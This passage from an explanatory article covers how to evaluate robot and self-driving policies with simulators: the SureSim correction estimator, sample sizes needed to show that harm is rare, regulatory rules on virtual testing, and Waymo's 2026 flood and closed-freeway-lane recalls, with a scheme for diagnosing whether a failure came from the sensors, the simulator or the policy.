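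The whole evaluation also took only 100 GPU-hours on H100 processors for up to 35 hours of simulated robot time, or roughly 3 GPU-hours per simulated hour. ReSim needed 30 GPU-hours per simulated hour, but it ran on older processors.

The outcome measured, however, was task progress. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each video from 0 to 5. A completed task scores 5, and an attempt that gets near the target object without touching it scores 2. Some scores in between are for runs that the world model spoiled, for example by making the object disappear as the gripper touched it. This partial credit is sensible because it avoids attributing the simulator's faults to the policy. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901.

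The scoring does not measure safety, so a robot that knocked a glass off the table and then completed its task could score 5. The comparison also does not test absolute rates, because the 0-to-5 score and the leaderboard score are on different scales.

The researchers also edited the starting images to look like places such as an operating room, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, which the researchers take as a sign that the method could test policies before they are used in such places. But the leaderboard came from ordinary settings, and the comparison included no robot in a real mine. The high correlation therefore shows only that the policies kept nearly the same order when the simulated background changed.

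The *RedVLA* results suggest that the best policies at a task are not necessarily the safest, so a simulator that ranks policies correctly by success may not rank them correctly by safety. In each of the three families of policy tested, the version that was better at ordinary tasks was also easier to provoke into unsafe behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 90.5% of the hazardous episodes, while the older OpenVLA completed 76.5% and behaved unsafely in 64.9%. A weaker policy often fails to reach the object, so it also often fails to reach a knife on top of it.

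### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Matched trials can also correct a simulator's predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that estimates a policy's average real-world score from many simulated trials and a small number of real ones.

The engineers draw n + N situations at random from those the robot will face, and simulate all of them. They then pick n of these at random and run the real robot in them as well. If fᵢ is the simulated score in situation i and Yᵢ is the real one, the estimate is

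$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second is the average of the real score minus the simulated score in the matched trials. Suppose the delivery robot completes 90% of 1,050 simulated deliveries. The engineers also run the real robot in 50 of those situations. It completes 80% of them, while the simulated robot completes 92% of the same 50. The correction is −12 percentage points, so the estimated real-world completion rate is 78%.

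The method gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, even if the simulator is inaccurate. It requires that scores lie between fixed limits, that the situations are independent random draws from the conditions of interest, and that the real trials are a random selection from those situations. If the engineers run the real robot only on cloudy days, the correction won't account for the simulator's errors on sunlit stairs.

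A poor simulator makes the interval wide instead of making it wrong. Once there are plenty of simulated trials, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, and its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)+\text{Var}(f)-2\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

An estimate from real trials alone would have a variance of Var(Y)/n. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, adding the simulator reduces the estimate's variance only if their correlation is above one half.

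This correlation differs from the one in *RoboWorld*, which compares the average scores of different policies. SureSim depends on the simulator predicting in which situations a single policy will perform poorly. A simulator might rank eight policies almost perfectly and still predict those situations badly.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with a conventional physics simulator as the counterpart. They made a three-dimensional model of each object from a photograph and took extra simulated objects from an existing library. Each experiment used 60 matched trials:

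| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

In the tomato policy's test, 700 extra simulated trials reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Needing a quarter fewer real trials is useful, but the engineers have to weigh that against the work of building the simulator. The guarantee is only approximate because the library objects were not a random sample from the same collection as the real ones.

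In the test with no saving, the general policy did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. Rare harm is a more extreme case. With a fall rate of one in 10,000, sixty matched deliveries would contain 0.006 falls on average, so the real robot would almost certainly not fall in any of them. If the simulator had missed the danger at the stairs, the correction would therefore not fix the mistake. The confidence interval would still be valid, but it would be 0.16 wide, which is 1,600 times the robot's safety budget.

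### How many safe trials it takes to show that harm is rare

If a robot falls with probability r on each delivery, independently of the others, the probability of n deliveries without a fall is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the engineers need enough fall-free deliveries that a robot with a rate of r would have managed them at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

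The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The delivery robot therefore needs about 30,000 real deliveries without a fall. At 90 seconds each, that is 750 hours of driving, which ten robots running nonstop could finish in just over three days. Cars need far more driving. To show that new software beats Waymo's past rate of one pedestrian-injury crash per 39 million miles, the company would need 117 million miles without such a crash, or about seven months of driving at its current pace. Strictly, the count would have to restart whenever the software changed.

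A robot that only just meets its budget will nearly always fail this test. A robot with a true rate of one fall in 20,000 deliveries, half of what the budget allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a fall. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 285,000. The test can continue after one fall, but the number of deliveries needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

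By comparison, the studies in this field are very small. If one policy had completed all 1,600 real trials in the Veo study without causing harm, the result would have ruled out only harm rates above about one in 530 trials.

Simulated deliveries are far cheaper. At *RoboWorld*'s speed, 30,000 of them would take about 2,150 GPU-hours. But they show only how often the robot falls in the simulator. For matched deliveries,

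$$P(\text{real fall}) \le P(\text{simulated fall}) + P(\text{real fall but no simulated fall})$$

The engineers can estimate the first term on the right as precisely as they like by running more simulations. The second term is the rate of missed dangers, which only real trials can measure, and the 3/r rule also applies to it. Suppose a very long simulation shows a fall rate of one in 100,000. That leaves an allowance of nine falls per 100,000 deliveries for missed dangers, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 33,000 matched real deliveries without a miss. This is more than the 30,000 the engineers would have needed without a simulator.

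The engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing encounters with a danger instead of whole deliveries. If the robot meets sunlit stairs in one delivery out of 100, and the engineers allot half of the permitted falls to those stairs, the limit is one fall in 200 encounters. Showing that the robot meets this limit takes about 600 approaches to the stairs without a fall. At two minutes per approach, with the robot in a harness, the test takes about 20 hours.

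This shortcut works only if the estimate that one delivery in 100 meets sunlit stairs is right. The approaches must also vary as much as real ones do, because 600 runs along the same line on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one run. Finally, the other half of the budget must cover every other danger, including any that nobody has listed. Simulation helps most with this last condition, because a search like the one in the Veo study can help identify which encounters to stage.

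The engineers can also learn more from each approach by recording how far from the edge the robot stops, instead of only whether it falls. Stopping distances vary from run to run even when there are no falls, so a few dozen matched approaches could reveal that the real robot stops 20 centimetres closer to the edge than the simulated one. SureSim could use these distances if the engineers converted them to scores between 0 and 1. However, it would estimate the average stopping distance, while falls come from the worst cases.

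### When regulators accept simulation as evidence

Makers of automated vehicles can't prove safety by real driving alone, so regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence, with conditions.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its introductory text calls for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulators and models used in testing. One part of the regulation lists the components of an assessment of a toolchain's credibility and the documentation that each requires. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on the same subject.

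The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March, left the credibility rules unchanged. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. These cars must pass tests such as stopping for a small object just beyond the top of a downward ramp or behind a bend. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. The test therefore checks whether the car reacts to something its sensors should detect, and the car could still miss a smaller child or animal.

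The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027, six months after the United Nations (2026) issued its notification on 30 July.

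UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel set of UN rules that requires virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation can't replace the other two. The authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests in simulation. Any such test should stay within what the toolchain can simulate, according to an explanatory proposal from the European Commission that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises.

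The UN forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe the draft rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer that relies on simulation will therefore have to argue that its simulator is credible. A high correlation between simulated and real success rates would be weak evidence for that. Matched trials that count safety violations, with a limit on how many the simulator could have missed, would be much stronger evidence.

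## After deployment: finding the dangers the simulator missed

Tests before deployment cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include. The deployed delivery robot will meet others, and its engineers need a way to notice them and work out whether they resulted from a flaw in the simulator.

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case. Waymo calls simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safety, and its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. US law requires manufacturers to report any safety defect they find to the regulator, NHTSA, which publishes the reports. This includes defects in driving software, so a recall may involve only a software update or a change to where the cars may go.

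### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It said the defect was that a car "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, and it left the field for the cause blank.

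On this account, Waymo's car failed mainly in how it responded. Unlike Tesla's system in the low-visibility crashes, it noticed the problem in time to slow down, but then it did the wrong thing.

This doesn't completely clear the sensors, because the car may have had no way to tell how deep the water was. Depth would then be an estimation gap, and the policy would have to act on a probability. Suppose the water is impassable with probability p, driving into impassable water costs c_flood, and stopping costs c_stop, which on a fast road includes the risk that the car behind doesn't stop. Stopping is better than driving on when

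$$p\,c_{\text{flood}} > c_{\text{stop}}$$

Suppose the penalty is 100 for driving into the flood and 5 for stopping. The car should then stop whenever p is above 5%. If the training simulator let cars drive through deep water unharmed, c_flood would be close to zero and the policy would learn to keep going. But if designers set the stopping penalty at 60, the car would drive on unless p was above 60%, even with a perfect simulator, and someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which mistake was responsible.

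### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. The final remedy was still under development when the regulator, NHTSA, sent Waymo *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) on 11 May.

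Nine days after that letter, a storm hit Atlanta and another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo said in a statement printed by Quartz (2026) that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The difference matters because the car responded correctly only if it chose to stop, rather than stalling in the water. One passenger told AJC (2026) that her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, so in her case the fallback action was itself unsafe.

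Waymo said the roads had flooded before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. Official alerts are only one signal it uses, but the restriction evidently didn't keep every car out of the water. AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, and Waymo didn't answer. A weather restriction can't help there, so safety would again depend on how the car responds to water. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, and TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* put the total at five cities.

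### Closed freeway lanes

A second problem has proved harder to fix.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars |
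| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, without a finished remedy |

Waymo explained the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made a car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures planned in advance and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

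Waymo was giving passengers freeway rides again by late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026), but its cars then began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites new recall documents that list eight autumn incidents up to 6 November and three more on 9 November. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in that period, or roughly 2 million miles per incident. The rate per freeway mile must be higher. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

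California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite the company's corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed the practice, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On 30 November, Rivers reported that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

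*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a second recall, involving police officers directing traffic, that Waymo filed on 19 November along with the freeway recall. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. A policy that remembers the last few seconds should be able to handle this, since the officer's instruction still applies when the car can't see the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the cars on 6 November.

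Claims Journal also reports a new NHTSA inquiry into an older fix. In December 2025, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars, after stopping for a school bus, sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is investigating happened after the update. The investigators have not yet decided whether the update failed.

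The problem may have returned because the engineers fixed only the recorded incidents and not the wider class they belonged to, or because the new incidents had a different cause. Waymo has not published enough about the autumn incidents to tell which.

### What the crash figures add

Waymo's safety record looks very different when measured in crashes. Waymo reported that, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, or about 78 instead of 435. In an earlier analysis covering 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) also found 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

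The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how Waymo constructs the human benchmark. They take mileage from state records and crash counts from police reports, and match both to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and operating locations.

Waymo produced this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but chance can't explain a gap this large. With only three serious crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, and even 15% would be very good. The choice of benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the human figures include driving through storms in which Waymo suspends its service, for example, some of the reduction comes from staying off the road. Passengers are safer either way, but that part of the reduction wouldn't show how well the cars drive in a storm.

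The figures show that a fleet prepared largely in simulation can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. How much the simulator contributed is unclear from these figures, because Waymo's cars also benefit from real driving data, several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, remote staff and restrictions on where they go.

The crash figures would also have been a poor way to discover the closed-lane problem, which put the workers behind the cones in danger. The autumn's eleven incidents added no crashes. Even if one entry into a closed lane in a hundred led to a serious crash (an invented figure), eleven entries would add only 0.11 serious crashes on average.

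### Whether the simulator was at fault

In February 2026, Waymo showed that its World Model could generate a flooded street, and in May it recalled its cars because they drove into floods. This does not necessarily mean that the simulated water was wrong.

The public documents don't support that conclusion, because they don't show whether Waymo trained or tested the recalled software in that simulator, or on floods of any kind. The scene in the announcement was a cul-de-sac under still water, whereas the recall concerned faster roads. The incident in San Antonio could have had any of several causes. The training may have included no floods on such roads, or included them without any harm to the simulated cars. The simulation may have been accurate but the penalty for stopping set too high. Waymo may also have seen the behaviour in testing and judged it too rare to matter.

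For the same reason, the recalls aren't evidence that simulators in general need higher fidelity, though they do show that very large-scale preparation in simulation didn't prevent these failures.

### Classifying a failure

The company that runs the robot or car can find out much more than an outsider, because it has the sensor recordings, the simulator and the exact version of the policy that failed. With these, its engineers can sort each failure into one of four classes:

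| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors didn't reveal the danger | Neither a person nor a newly trained classifier can find it in the raw recordings | Add a sensor or restrict the task |
| The simulator didn't include the danger | The recordings reveal it, but no training or test scene contained anything like it | Add it in many variations and retrain |
| The simulator got the danger wrong | The policy that failed in reality is safe in a simulated copy of the incident | Correct the simulator using the recordings, then retrain |
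| The policy responded wrongly to a well-simulated danger | The policy also fails in the copy, and training included similar scenes | Change the penalties, priorities or fallback action, then retrain |

Making the simulator more realistic fixes a failure only when the simulator misrepresented the danger. A more realistic simulated flood wouldn't help a car whose designers had penalised stopping too heavily.

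The same kind of accident can belong to different classes, depending on its cause. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column about the June recall, points out that a car may enter a construction zone because it misses the closure sign or because it ranks the risks in the wrong order. Some failures also have more than one cause, a possibility Waymo left open by using "and/or" to describe the Bay Area incidents.

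Suppose that one October afternoon a caretaker finds the delivery robot with a front wheel over the top step. The engineers look at the recordings first. The depth camera's recording is missing a large patch of readings, but the colour image clearly shows the edge of the step, so the robot's sensors did capture the danger. The engineers had trained the robot on sunlit stairs, so the simulator included the danger too.

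Next they rebuild the incident in the simulator and run the same policy 100 times, since a single run could be safe by luck. The robot stops 40 centimetres short of the edge every time, so something in the simulator must be wrong. It could be the camera or the brakes. To check, they replace the simulated depth readings with the recorded ones, much as Lambertenghi and colleagues gave their driving system real sensor readings. This works only while the simulated robot stays close to the real one's path, but a few seconds are enough. The robot now drives on towards the edge, so the problem is the simulated camera.

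The cause is the time of year. The engineers recorded the stairs in July and simulated patches of missing data 10 centimetres wide, but in October, when the sun is lower, the real patches are 60 centimetres wide. Correcting the patch size might take an afternoon, whereas modelling the brakes in more detail would have taken days without preventing the problem.

If the San Antonio car saved its sensor data, Waymo can compare its simulated floods with a real one. Engineers can also search older recordings for near-misses that a crash count would leave out, such as trips on which a car detected deep water and drove on without harm.

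### Varying the incident and lifting the restriction

If the engineers train the robot only on a copy of the October afternoon, it may learn to handle little besides that afternoon. They need to vary the height of the sun, the robot's speed, its angle of approach and the polish on the floor. Combining four values of each gives 256 scenes. The engineers should keep some of these out of training and use them for the final test.

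The trade column suggests varying the car's speed, cone positions, nearby traffic behaviour and closure type for construction zones. It also describes World Engine, a research system from a University of Hong Kong team and its partners, which finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variations for testing and further training.

The set should include harmless lookalikes too. A car that has learned to stop for floods must still drive through puddles, because an unnecessary stop on a fast road could cause a crash. The engineers also have to repeat their older tests. According to the column, researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan found a "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a driving policy in some situations and worsens it in others.

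Until the fix has passed these tests, the engineers should keep the robot away from the danger with a rule that doesn't depend on whatever failed. Closing the corridor every afternoon is better than relying on the robot to detect glare. Waymo's freeway pause works the same way, because a car that never enters a freeway doesn't have to recognise a closed lane on one. Waymo's flood restriction was less disruptive but relied on knowing where water would appear.

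Engineers then have to confirm the fix in real driving, which can take a long time. If cars entered closed lanes once per 2 million miles before the fix, the 3/r rule requires about 6 million miles without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Waymo's whole fleet could drive that far in about ten days, but road workers would be at risk if the fix had failed. A hundred cars with safety drivers, each covering 200 miles a day, would need 300 days. It would be much quicker to send those cars past known closures and count how many they try to enter.
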